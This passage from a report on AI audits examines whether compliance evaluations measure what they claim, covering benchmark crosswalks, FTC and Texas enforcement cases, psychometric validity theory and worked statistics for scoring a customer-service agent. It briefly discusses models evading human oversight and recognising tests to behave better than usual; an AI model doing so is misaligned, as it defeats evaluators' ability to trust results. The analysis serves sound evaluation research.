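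Michael Power, a professor of accounting, analysed this kind of substitution in *The Audit Society* (1997), his book on the spread of auditing through British public life. He argued that things must be made checkable before auditors can check them. This requires a body of knowledge that others accept as legitimate, and organisations that produce records to which auditors can apply it. Where performance itself is hard to check, auditors tend to examine the organisation's own system of control. The audit then reassures outsiders, though how much it has established remains unclear. Power also observed that a failed audit usually leads to calls for more auditing.

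Much of the AI market fits this description. An auditor in Illinois will mainly check whether a developer followed its own framework, and another audit revealed the poor enforcement of New York's audit law. COMPL-AI fits only in part. It replaced "interpretable" with something that could be scored, but it also left three requirements blank and explained why, which people performing a ritual would have little reason to do. It also criticised its own instruments, calling many privacy benchmarks simplistic and brittle. Power's theory is better at explaining why people want a checkable substitute than at telling a good substitute from a bad one, which takes evidence about the particular test.

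The European Commission could ask for such evidence before anyone relies on a crosswalk. But its own technical standards are late, and if it rejected the available crosswalks, companies would ask what to use instead. Academic reviewers can check quotations from the Act for accuracy, but they would need a separate study to establish that each benchmark measures what the clause requires.

### Which risks 194,955 questions cover

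In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a crosswalk to look for gaps. They checked which model characteristics in the EU's code of practice the questions in popular benchmarks could test. The code lists 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (things it tends to do).

The researchers selected five benchmarks that appeared in public documents from five large developers. They added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. Experts labelled a sample of 597 by hand, and the researchers compared three language models against those labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts most closely, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers then used it to label all the questions.

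On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, meaning to present false information as fact, 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, and 17.2% concerned discriminatory bias. These three shares alone add up to 110% because a question could carry several labels. The researchers calculated each share within each of the six benchmarks and then averaged the results, so that the largest benchmark would not dominate.

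Five categories had no questions at all:

- evading human oversight
- self-replication or self-improvement
- automated AI research and development
- collusion with other AI systems
- conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems

Some other topics had almost no questions. The model found 31 on offensive hacking, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and five on autonomy.

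The large numbers need to be read as carefully as the zeros. The biggest benchmark, MMLU, consists of exam questions, and 88,648 of them count as tests of hallucination because a wrong answer to a factual question is treated as a hallucination. But a student who gets a chemistry question wrong isn't necessarily making things up. The vast majority of the 9,502 questions labelled as testing images, sound or other media are pure text, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram. The questions on misalignment with human values mostly test knowledge of ethical theories.

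These errors accumulate when Prandi and colleagues group the categories into four broad risks. They report 88.2% coverage for "harmful manipulation", based on 171,846 questions. Most of these questions concern hallucination or bias, and only 642, about one in 270, concern manipulation, persuasion or deception. The paper lists the components, but a company could quote the 88.2% alone in a compliance file without writing anything false.

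The zeros also support a narrower conclusion than they appear to, because six benchmarks are a small part of the field. The researchers left out coding tests because they saw little direct relevance to safety, though some might bear on automated AI research. They also left out SecureBio's tests, which their own review lists among those that OpenAI and Anthropic report. They acknowledge that developers also commission confidential evaluations from outside groups such as METR and Apollo. A hand-labelled sample of 597 gives little evidence of how well the AI judge detects very rare categories. Still, the central finding is believable, because an exam question can hardly test whether a model would hide its actions from a supervisor.

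Both projects show that crosswalks are useful for finding gaps. Researchers can see from COMPL-AI's blank rows which tests nobody has built, and Prandi and colleagues used their gaps to argue that regulators should also ask for other evidence, such as adversarial testing and monitoring in use. A crosswalk becomes misleading when a reader takes a filled row as proof of compliance. To guard against this, it could include a column for evidence that each test measures its requirement, left empty where there is none.

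### From the checklist to accepted practice

Buyers often turn a legal text into a list of questions for sellers. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI*, suggested doing this with the terms of a Texas settlement over an AI product for hospitals. Those terms require the seller to disclose how it defines and calculates its accuracy figures, and a hospital would do well to ask for that. The hospital's purchasing officer, though, may only have to record that the seller answered. She could ask for a validation study, but she may have no statistician to read it, and a colleague is waiting for the software.

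When people cite a method or finding, they tend to leave out its qualifications. COMPL-AI states in a footnote that it is "not an official auditing software" and that readers should not interpret its results as legally binding. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) nevertheless reports that none of the models COMPL-AI examined "are fully compliant with the Act's requirements". The slip began in the original paper, where Guldimann and colleagues describe the same conclusion from an earlier study as in line with their own findings. Benchmark scores cannot establish either compliance with the Act or a breach of it.

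*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a paper about weak measurement in AI evaluation, similarly overstates the scope of the study that mapped the 194,955 questions. It cites the study's zeros as applying to "the entire public benchmark corpus", but the study covered six benchmarks. An author or reviewer could have caught the error by opening the cited study, but reviewers rarely check background citations, and the broader claim better suits the paper's argument.

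By the last step, people defend a test by pointing out that it is widely used. An auditor who uses the customary method can easily defend that choice if something goes wrong, while one who departs from it must explain why. A judge could consider whether the method works, but usually does so only if one side pays an expert to raise the question.

Lauren Edelman and colleagues studied how courts behave in this position. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), they analysed 1,024 US federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Anti-discrimination law was vague about what employers had to do, so employers created grievance procedures, written policies and formal evaluations to show good faith. Edelman and colleagues looked for three judicial responses:

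- **Reference:** the judge mentions such a structure.
- **Relevance:** the judge treats it as bearing on whether the employer discriminated.
- **Deference:** the judge infers lawful treatment from its existence without examining whether it works.

Edelman and her colleagues found that courts deferred to employers' compliance structures more often over time. The employers had in effect helped to write the law that bound them, a process Edelman called "legal endogeneity".

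Edelman's theory fits the end of the sequence best, because it explains how a company's paperwork can become a court's standard. California's SB 813 writes the middle response into law by requiring courts to treat certain AI audits as relevant but not conclusive. A judge who takes that requirement seriously will still ask what the auditor tested. It is unknown whether busy courts will keep asking. Employment cases from the last century, where the practices took decades to spread, are only a rough guide.

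### What happened when authorities asked for the evidence

Consumer-protection law can interrupt this process by letting an authority ask a seller what supports a claim. Texas did so with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes hospital patients' records. According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000 (the same limit).

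By a common statistical rule of thumb, a company that wants 95% confidence that its severe error rate is below one in 100,000 must check about 300,000 random summaries and find no severe errors. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so a sample of that size was possible.

How the company looked for errors matters just as much. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that Pieces picked summaries at random, a second AI flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviewed the flagged ones. Suppose 300,000 summaries contain six severe hallucinations, a true rate of two per 100,000, and the AI flags only two of them. If the physician confirms both, the measured rate would be 0.67 per 100,000, which would support the advertisement. To find the other four, physicians would also have to read a sample of the summaries the AI passed.

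The Texas Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024), called Pieces Technologies' metrics "likely inaccurate" but gave no corrected rate. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces denied wrongdoing and said the press release misrepresented the agreement. The company also argued that the industry had no standard for classifying hallucinations, so it had spent years building its own. Even if no standard existed, a company that creates its own has more reason to show that it works.

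Pieces paid no penalty under the settlement. For five years, unless the settlement ends early, it must disclose how it defines and calculates any accuracy metric it advertises, and warn customers about known harmful uses. In September 2025 Smarter Technologies bought the company and announced a new product that combines both firms' software. The announcement promises that "every note is accurate, compliant, and optimized for reimbursement". It includes figures for time saved and revenue gained but no hallucination rate. The disclosure requirement does little about this promise of accuracy, because the promise contains no metric to explain.

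The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had firmer evidence against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company advertised 98.3% accuracy and aimed the tool mainly at marketing and other everyday writing. Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis, training it on research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT. The 98.3% came from the students' tests on academic text, and Workado had run no tests on the kind of writing its customers submitted.

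The students had also tested other kinds of text and posted the results online. On non-academic writing, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Both figures can be right because accuracy also counts the human texts. For example, a detector that catches 53 of 100 AI-written texts and clears 96 of 100 human ones is correct on 149 of 200, or 74.5%.

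The FTC blurred this distinction when it announced the case, although the complaint had made it clear. The announcement gave the "accuracy rate" as 53%, and an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But a coin toss would also have wrongly accused half of the human writers. The FTC's case was still sound, since 74.5% is far below 98.3%.

The FTC approved the final order by 3 votes to 0 in August 2025. Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of its detectors unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and it must keep that evidence afterwards. It also has to notify customers and file compliance reports for four years, and each breach of the order could cost it up to $53,088.

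The FTC brought a case against IntelliVision, a maker of facial-recognition software that claimed "zero gender or racial bias" without defining "bias". The company also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. It had submitted its algorithm to the US standards agency NIST, whose public results showed that it was not among the top performers, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. In a separate statement, Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, argued that a seller who leaves "bias" undefined must be able to support every reasonable interpretation of it, including equal rates of false matches and missed matches across groups. Under the same principle, an AI assurance provider that certified a system as "safe" or "fair" without defining the term would have to support every reasonable interpretation of it. The FTC has since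 made its order against IntelliVision final.

In both FTC cases, someone else had already tested the product and published the results. Nobody seems to have done so for Pieces, and that dispute ended with each side standing by its own account. Authorities can therefore expose an unsupported claim much more easily when independent test results are public, but few buyers of AI audits have such results to consult.

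The required standard for AI performance claims, "competent and reliable evidence," is also still being defined, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), which says it will probably involve information about training and testing. The advertising industry's own watchdog has started to look at whether the evidence matches the claim. Protzmann's *AI Washing and the Law* reports that it flagged Microsoft's productivity claims for its Copilot assistant because they rested on users' perceptions, which can differ from how much work people actually get done.

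Enforcement has continued, but its direction is disputed. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service. In July 2026 it had proposed a policy under which companies that "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states could be deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, objected that the government may not be the arbiter of truth and urged the agency to focus on protecting consumers. Under such a policy, a developer that adjusted a model to meet a state's anti-discrimination rules might have to defend the change as accurate without any agreed test of accuracy.

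## What evidence shows that an AI evaluation measures what it claims

Like AI evaluators, psychologists and educators measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or mathematical ability, so they too have had to work out what counts as "competent and reliable evidence" for a test result. They have worked on this for much longer, and most of their validity theory carries over to AI.

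### From a score to a decision

An employer can check whether a block-stacking test predicts good factory work by comparing scores with output, but a psychologist measuring anxiety has no such record to compare with. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed that in such cases researchers work out what else should be true if the test measures the construct, then check whether it is.

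"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives an example in which scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Someone who uses the test only to predict sweating needs no further justification. Once they call it a test of "anxiety proneness", they have to consider other explanations for the scores. The test might measure academic ambition, in which case the scores should also correlate with students' career aims. If they don't, but do correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, the anxiety interpretation becomes more believable.

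Four decades later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the meaning of a score, not to the test. On this view, calling a benchmark "validated" is incomplete without a stated use, since a benchmark that compares two chatbots well may be useless for deciding whether either should answer medical questions. Messick had already written in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) that validity is a matter of degree, and later findings can raise or lower it.

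Messick counted the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this uses one word for two incompatible aims, supporting what a score means and supporting what people do with it. Compliance work gives some reason to separate them. An auditor might establish that an agent leaks an address in 2% of conversations, but no further testing can settle whether 2% is acceptable. Certifying the agent as "safe" implies both that the leak rate is accurate and that it is acceptable, so the certificate's author should support both claims.

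Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, noticed that the literature gave testers plenty of guidance on how to collect evidence and much less on which evidence a given case needed. Kane's solution was to let the details of the interpretation determine the evidence. For the customer-service agent that scored 94 on 200 prompts, the full argument would run roughly like this:

1. The AI judge marked correctly, so the agent handled 188 of the 200 prompts acceptably.
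2. The agent would do about as well on other prompts of the same sort.
3. It would do about as well with real customers.
4. An agent that does this well is "safe" in the sense the certificate intends.
5. A shop can therefore let it handle accounts without a person checking.

Running the same test again provides some evidence for the second step and almost none for the others.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) applies similar reasoning to decisions about people. It describes a hypothetical employer whose model predicts which workers will stay for a year. Managers read a low score as a lack of diligence and reject the applicant. The prediction may be accurate, but people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers, so its accuracy is not evidence that low scorers lack diligence. The employer's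 records also cover only the people it hired, so they are a weak guide to applicants it would previously have rejected.

### Evidence an auditor can ask for

Testers sort the evidence into a few kinds, and an auditor without statistical training could ask the assessor who tested the agent about each one.

| Evidence | What it concerns | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the prompts fairly sample the situations the claim covers | Where did the 200 prompts come from, and which customer messages do they leave out? |
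| Criterion | Whether scores agree with an independent record of the thing claimed | Do agents with higher scores go on to cause fewer confirmed data leaks? |
| Convergent | Whether different methods of measuring the construct agree | Did expert testers who worked without the script find the same weaknesses? |
| Discriminant | Whether scores stay unaffected by things the construct excludes | Does a polite reply that leaks an address score worse than a blunt one that doesn't? |
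| Reliability | Whether repeating the measurement gives the same result | How much does the score move with a second run or a different judge? |

To gather content evidence, the tester describes everything the claim covers and samples systematically from that description. The usual weakness is missing topics, as with the six benchmarks that had no questions on evading human oversight. Messick calls this construct underrepresentation. The opposite fault, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when scores also depend on something the claim doesn't cover, as when a wordy maths question partly tests reading.

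Criterion evidence is often the most persuasive kind, but the criterion can be faulty. Mukundan and colleagues point out that arrest records reflect where the police patrol as well as who offends, so a model that predicts arrests well does not necessarily measure dangerousness. Complaints about a customer-service agent have a similar defect, because customers who give up may never complain.

The evidence is better for software that detects a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The disease has visible signs, and researchers compared the software's results with those of ophthalmologists. Mukundan and colleagues accept this as good evidence that the software detects the disease in such photographs. A particular clinic would need further study to decide whether to refer patients based on the software's results, because its patients and image quality may differ from those in the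 comparison.

Convergent and discriminant evidence can give a rough estimate of how much of the variation in test scores reflects the intended construct. Cronbach and Meehl use the example of a creativity test, with "creativity" defined as independent of knowledge. If scores correlate 0.40 with an arithmetic test, at least 0.40² = 16% of their reliable variation is unrelated to creativity. If they correlate 0.60 with a laboratory task that demands some creativity, then tentatively at least 0.60² = 36% reflects creativity. The creative share is therefore between 36% and 84%. An assessor could do the same calculation with ratings of the agent's politeness, where a high correlation would be a warning that the evaluation partly measures politeness.

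Reliability is the easiest of these to demonstrate and to overrate. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency, meaning that a test's items all give similar results, can lower validity. For example, a test made up of two hundred rewordings of one question about refunds would produce very consistent results but cover little beyond that question.

### What a score of 94 can support

Assume for now that the AI judge marks perfectly and that the prompts are a random sample of what customers send. The score still carries sampling error, because another 200 prompts would have given a slightly different result. The usual formula gives a standard error of

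**√(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.017**

or 1.7 points. About twice that on either side gives a 95% interval of roughly 91 to 97. The interval is wider if the prompts resemble one another. Suppose the assessor wrote 20 prompts and had a language model reword each of them ten times. If the agent treats all ten versions alike, the test contains closer to 20 independent observations than 200, and the interval could be about three times as wide.

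Next, drop the assumption that the judge is perfect. Suppose it misses half of the real failures and wrongly flags 1% of the good replies. These are the two error rates that forensic researchers try to measure for human examiners. If *p* is the true failure rate, then the observed rate of 6% is made up of half of *p* plus 1% of everything else:

**0.06 = 0.5*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.05 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.10**

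The agent fails about 10% of the time, so the 94 should have been about 90. The correction also increases sampling error, so the 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from about 3.5% to 17%, even if the assessor knows the judge's error rates exactly.

In practice the assessor has to estimate these rates. If people found 20 real failures in a sample and the judge had caught 10 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anything from 27% to 73%. Across that range, an observed failure rate of 6% corresponds to a true failure rate between about 7% and 19%.

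An assessor may prefer to report how often the judge agrees with people, which sounds much better. Suppose 200 replies include 20 real failures, and the judge flags 10 of them along with 2 good replies. The judge and the people agree on 188 replies, or 94%, but a judge that passed everything would agree with them on 180, or 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Given how often each side passes a reply, that is 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.852, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.852) ÷ (1 − 0.852), or about 0.59. For scores that decide deployment or compliance, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on a closely related coefficient.

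An overall score also hides how serious the failures are. Suppose 40 of the 200 prompts try to make the agent reveal another customer's data, and the judge finds no leaks. An agent that leaked data on 7% of such prompts would still pass all 40 in about one test out of 20, so the true rate could be as high as about 7%, or 14% if the judge catches only half of the leaks.

More prompts and better statistics can shrink all of these uncertainties, but they can't make up for prompts that differ from real use. With 20,000 prompts of the same kind, the interval around 94 would narrow to between 93.7 and 94.3. But suppose the assessor wrote short, civil prompts, while 15% of real messages are long, angry disputes in which the agent fails 40% of the time. If it fails on 6% of the rest, its overall failure rate is 0.85 × 6% + 0.15 × 40%, or about 11%. The true score is then about 89, far outside that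 interval. The assessor could have corrected for this by giving disputes more weight, but only if the test had included some.

Testing a model alone can also miss problems that arise when people use it. Mukundan and colleagues describe a preregistered study in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The language models did well when researchers tested them alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group with its usual resources. This was partly because the people using the models left out information or did not follow good advice.

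### What published evaluations report

Few published evaluations contain enough information for calculations like these. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored results, and only about 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests for comparing models. Assessors often start from these benchmarks when they build compliance tests, even though the benchmarks were published for research, where a rough measure can be good enough for tracking progress.

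Caban looked at 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. This share can't be generalized to the whole field, because he chose papers to illustrate different kinds of failure and five of them involved no rating. He also concluded that about 80% of the papers used an unsuitable measure, an incomplete one or none. That finding is less certain, because the estimates from his four raters (himself and three language models) ranged from 61% to 84%.

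The language models performed best on questions whose answers were stated in the paper, such as which statistic it used. When Caban asked them to back up their answers with quotations, 8% to 10% of the quotations did not appear in the source.

Caban also reports how closely automated graders agreed with human annotators. Two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. Against human marks, a single GPT-4o-mini judge reached 0.567, a panel of three language models reached 0.432, and a simple text-matching program reached 0.049, hardly better than chance. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and current judges may well do better. An assessor can check whether they do by having people mark a sample of the same replies.

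Some faults are easier to find because a useless agent can expose them. Caban cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Running such an agent through a test costs very little, and any assessor could do it before selling a certificate.

Caban illustrates how faults compound by multiplying the validity of three stages: creating the tasks, simulating the users and judging the results. A test that keeps 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal at these stages would keep 42% overall (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). The warning about compounding faults is sensible, but the product looks more exact than it is. Its factors are an overlap between sets of tasks, a correlation between outcomes and an agreement coefficient, and it's unclear what their product measures. Caban calls the formula a heuristic, and he could not obtain the third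 factor for any of the benchmarks he examined.

### Threats that are specific to AI

Psychologists have long worried about test candidates who have already seen the questions. The problem is much larger with language models, because developers train them on web text that includes many published tests. Suppose half of the 200 prompts were in the agent's training data, and it fails none of those and 12 of the other 100. It scores 94% overall but 88% on the unfamiliar prompts.

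Cronbach and Meehl pass on the point that a test remains a fair measure if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but is a poor one if coaching improves only the scores. Similarly, training an agent on leaked test prompts might make it safer as well as raise its score. The assessor can check by writing new prompts and comparing the results. Mukundan and colleagues report that researchers did something similar for image recognition and found that models did worse on newly collected images than on the ImageNet test.

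Weak elicitation means the testers failed to bring out what a model can do. It matters most when a low score is reassuring. On the biology quiz from the Illinois example, with its 60% threshold, a tester who asks each question once might record 55%, while a determined user with search tools and several attempts might get 70% from the same model. The tester has no commercial reason to try harder. Assessors can report how much effort they made and try their method on a model they know has the ability but shows it only when prompted in a certain way. If they don't find the ability in that model, not finding it in other models is poor evidence that those models lack it.

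A model may also recognise that it is under test and behave better than usual. Mukundan and colleagues provide a general argument, written for hidden traits in people, that shows why this is so awkward. Let *o* stand for everything the assessor observes and *z* for a hidden property, here whether the agent is careful everywhere or only in tests. Any account of how the two relate has the form

**p(*o*, *z*) = p(*o*) × q(*z* | *o*)**

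where the observations determine only the first factor. If both kinds of agent would give the same replies to the test prompts, those replies fit both explanations equally well, and a million more prompts of the same kind would not separate them. The assessor needs an additional assumption or a different kind of evidence, such as replies from monitored real use, or test prompts that the model can't tell apart from real messages.

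Tests of agents often use another language model to play the customer, which adds a source of error. In a study that Caban describes, an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulated users also asked more questions and were more polite than real people. The agents did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than with speakers of Standard American English, and the simulations were also less accurate for AAVE speakers. A certificate based only on simulated users could therefore be least accurate for the customers the agent serves worst.

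Finally, the system may change after the test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that measure what people can do with and without AI. It lists model updates during a study as one threat to the study's conclusions, and recommends pinning, which means keeping the same model version until the study ends. A vendor can't keep the same version forever, and a new one may fix security problems.

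Rerunning the test after each update is a partial solution, but 200 prompts are too few. If an update raised the agent's failure rate from 6% to 10%, a standard comparison using 200 new prompts for each version would miss the change about two times in three. Catching it four times in five would take roughly 720 prompts per version. Changes to the agent's instructions or tools can matter as much as a new model.

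### Three published instruments

Three recent assessment methods offer examples of validity evidence. In each case, the researchers published enough data for readers to find the method's weaknesses, unlike sellers who publish only a score.

*Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (Meng, 2026) presents Graph-GAP, a method for scoring how far written policy is from something an auditor could check. It splits UNICEF's guidance on AI and children into 353 sentences and scores each for gaps in evidence, mechanism, governance and indicators. Averaging these scores gives each of the guidance's ten requirements a "GapScore". A separate "readiness" score concerns how easily organisations could put a requirement into practice.

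Meng reports nearly perfect agreement among three coders, from 0.93 to 1.0 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the coders were strict, moderate and loose versions of one rule-based program. Their agreement shows that the results don't depend much on the thresholds, but it is little evidence that the rules identify real gaps, because all three versions would share any mistake in the rules. The design also calls for language models and a set of sentences marked by people, which would be a harder test.

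To check the scores against outside evidence, Meng counted sentences about auditing and accountability in three other documents, including the EU AI Act, and compared the counts with the scores. The correlation was 0.214 for readiness and 0.395 for the GapScore. Meng calls these correlations relatively weak and treats them as exploratory. That caution is fair because, with only ten requirements to compare, the higher figure is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8.

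A high correlation would also have been hard to interpret, because frequent mentions of auditing could mean that a topic is well regulated or that it is a known problem. The readiness scale has a more basic fault. The text defines higher readiness as easier to implement, but the scoring table gives a 5 to measures that are "currently unfeasible". The ranking of the ten requirements is also fragile. When Meng randomly varied the weights of the four gaps, the average result corresponded to reversing the order of about 10 of the 45 possible pairs. Graph-GAP may help people find vague passages in a policy, but a company should not offer a GapScore as evidence of how well it protects children.

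*AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026) automates compliance checks for cybersecurity and privacy standards. It turns each requirement into conditions. For example, a company meets one rule if it has an approved access policy, multi-factor authentication is switched on, and that authentication covers at least 90% of accounts. The program can then show exactly which condition failed. AspisAI does not test the behaviour of AI systems, but vendors could easily extend the approach to AI rules, and its designers suggest doing so.

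In a test on a simulated power company, AspisAI gave the expected answer in all 11 cases and found all three gaps. One author wrote the criteria, rules, evidence and correct answers, so the result mainly shows that the program does what its author intended. Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that such a design risks "a benchmark that cannot fail".

They therefore looked for outside references. Of seven links AspisAI made between two security standards, four exactly matched NIST's official list, and three pointed to a neighbouring control. AspisAI also processed independent security data on Prometheus, a real software project, and flagged unresolved vulnerabilities and unsigned releases as gaps. Both checks are small, but AspisAI could have failed them, so they are more informative than the perfect score.

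The researchers also attacked their own program and found that it accepts whatever a company declares. A company that enters 95% for authentication coverage passes, whatever the real figure is. AspisAI's traceable record would lead an auditor to that unsupported number, but somebody would still have to check it.

The most thorough of these studies, *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026), examines the MAAC, in which a language model rates another model's response on nine dimensions, such as "hallucination control", using six questions for each. The study tested whether each set of six questions produced consistent scores, using Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency that is normally between 0 and 1. In the first full run, alpha ranged from −0.152 to 0.945. A negative value means that scores on the questions tend to move in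 opposite directions.

The questions for one dimension, "tool execution", were consistent enough with one another to pass an early check, with an alpha of 0.758 against a threshold of 0.70. But they measured the wrong thing, because the judge was marking models down for not using tools in tests that provided none. Doleh and colleagues found the fault by comparing tests with and without tools, a kind of discriminant check that a consistency figure can't replace.

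The researchers then revised the questions through seven rounds, testing each version on about 1,800 to 2,200 new responses. In the final version, all nine alphas were between 0.770 and 0.922, and 53 of the 54 questions were sufficiently related to their dimension. The exception was a question about hallucination, which had been redesigned several times. One dimension still fell short on the main measure of statistical fit, and all nine fell short on a second measure, which the researchers consider unreliable for scales this short. The first six revisions took four days in March 2026, so this kind of work need not delay certification for long.

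Doleh and colleagues conclude that the instrument is ready for basic empirical use, with caveats. That seems reasonable for research into how models differ, but the evidence is nearly all internal. DeepSeek-Chat V3 did all the rating, and no people rated the same responses. A judge that gave similar marks to all six questions based on a general impression would also produce high alphas. Early scores rose with task complexity, which the researchers take as a sign of sensitivity, but a judge that gives longer answers higher marks could produce the same pattern. Before anyone used "hallucination control" for compliance, people would need to count the false statements in a sample of responses and check that higher scores go with fewer of them.

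### A minimum validity file

Official guidance already covers much of this. Mukundan and colleagues describe a playbook that NIST publishes alongside its AI risk management framework. The playbook distinguishes construct validity from internal validity (whether the evidence supports the conclusion in the setting studied) and external validity (whether the conclusion carries over to other settings). It also warns about stand-ins for traits such as honesty, and recommends that organisations document their assumptions, consult domain experts and respond when people use a system outside the conditions it was tested in. The playbook is voluntary, but the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to address their assumptions about what their data measure and represent.

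Mukundan and colleagues propose turning such guidance into a "Validity Case", in which an institution answers seven questions about each claim it relies on. For the customer-service agent, a shorter file adapted to a compliance evaluation might contain the following, which also draws on the other evidence above.

| Entry | What the assessor records |
|---|---|
| Claim and use | The agent answers routine billing questions in English without disclosing other customers' data, and staff take over disputes |
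| Definition of failure | Written rules with borderline examples, clear enough for an outsider to apply |
| Source of prompts | A random sample of real messages plus hostile prompts, with a list of what is missing |
| Marking | The share of real failures the judge missed and of good replies it flagged, from a sample that people marked |
| Uncertainty | The corrected failure rate with its interval, and a separate result for each severe harm |
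| Outside evidence | A comparison with confirmed incidents or a different test method, or a statement that none exists |
| Rival explanations | Results on fresh prompts, the effort testers made, and any sign that the model recognised the test |
| Version and expiry | The model, instructions and tools tested, and the changes that would void the result |
| Limits and responsibility | Uses that the evidence does not support, and who can suspend the agent or answer a challenge |

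Most of this takes little time. Two people who each mark 400 replies at two minutes apiece need about 27 hours in total. If the true failure rate is 10%, the sample would contain about 40 failures, enough for a rough estimate of the judge's miss rate, to within about 15 percentage points. Outside evidence is harder to get, especially before launch, when no incidents have happened yet. If there is no outside evidence, the entry should be "none" and the claim should be narrower.

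The file is only useful if a reviewer can reject the claim. Mukundan and colleagues distinguish several outcomes. If a claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the meaning is clear but the evidence is thin, the institution can gather more, narrow the use or hold off. Good evidence for a limited use justifies only that use. If later evidence contradicts the claim, the institution should suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions. They add that a completed template alone provides no assurance, and that nobody has yet tested whether reviewers using their framework would reach consistent conclusions. A requirement to submit such a file could lead to completed forms that no one reads.

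### When people disagree about what to measure

One objection to requiring validity evidence is that the most important words in AI law have no single agreed meaning. If people can't agree on what "fair" means, nobody can show that a test measures it, and the requirement would rule out fairness audits.

People disagree about what fairness means, and sometimes their definitions conflict mathematically. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second are qualified. Software that selects exactly the qualified applicants makes no mistakes, yet its impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.40, far below the four-fifths threshold. To select 35 from each group, it would have to reject 15 qualified people from the first and accept 15 unqualified people from the second. Someone who defines fairness as equal accuracy will approve of selecting only the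 qualified applicants, while someone who defines it as equal selection rates will prefer selecting 35 from each group. Others may object that "qualified" already reflects unequal schooling.

Even people who care only about accurate predictions face a conflict between two reasonable demands on risk scores, according to a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that Mukundan and colleagues cite. One demand is that a score of 70% should mean a 70% chance of the outcome in every group. The other is that people with the same actual outcome should receive the same average score whatever their group. When the outcome is more common in one group, no score can meet both except in special cases such as perfect prediction. A single metric therefore can't show that a system is fair without qualification.

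But an auditor can still validate a narrower claim. Cronbach and Meehl had the same difficulty with "aggressiveness". One psychologist may use the word only for open assault while another includes hidden hostility, so the same evidence may convince the second that a test works and the first that it doesn't. They concluded that a tester must define the construct clearly enough for others to accept or reject it, and that anyone who rejects the definition must validate the test for themselves. By this standard, an auditor can check the claim that "the tool selected men and women at similar rates among last year's applicants", but not the claim that "the tool is fair".

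Statistics can't determine which definition of the measured property an evaluation should use. A vendor that chooses the definition after seeing the results can often find one that its product meets. Mukundan and colleagues recommend setting the standard of evidence before testing where possible, with advice from experts and the people the system will affect. The definition should be set the same way, ideally by someone other than the vendor.

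## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The vendor usually chooses and pays the evaluator, even when someone else defines what the evaluation must measure. An evaluator might soften a report to keep a client. Letting vendors choose can also fill the market with lenient tests, even if every evaluator reports exactly what they found.

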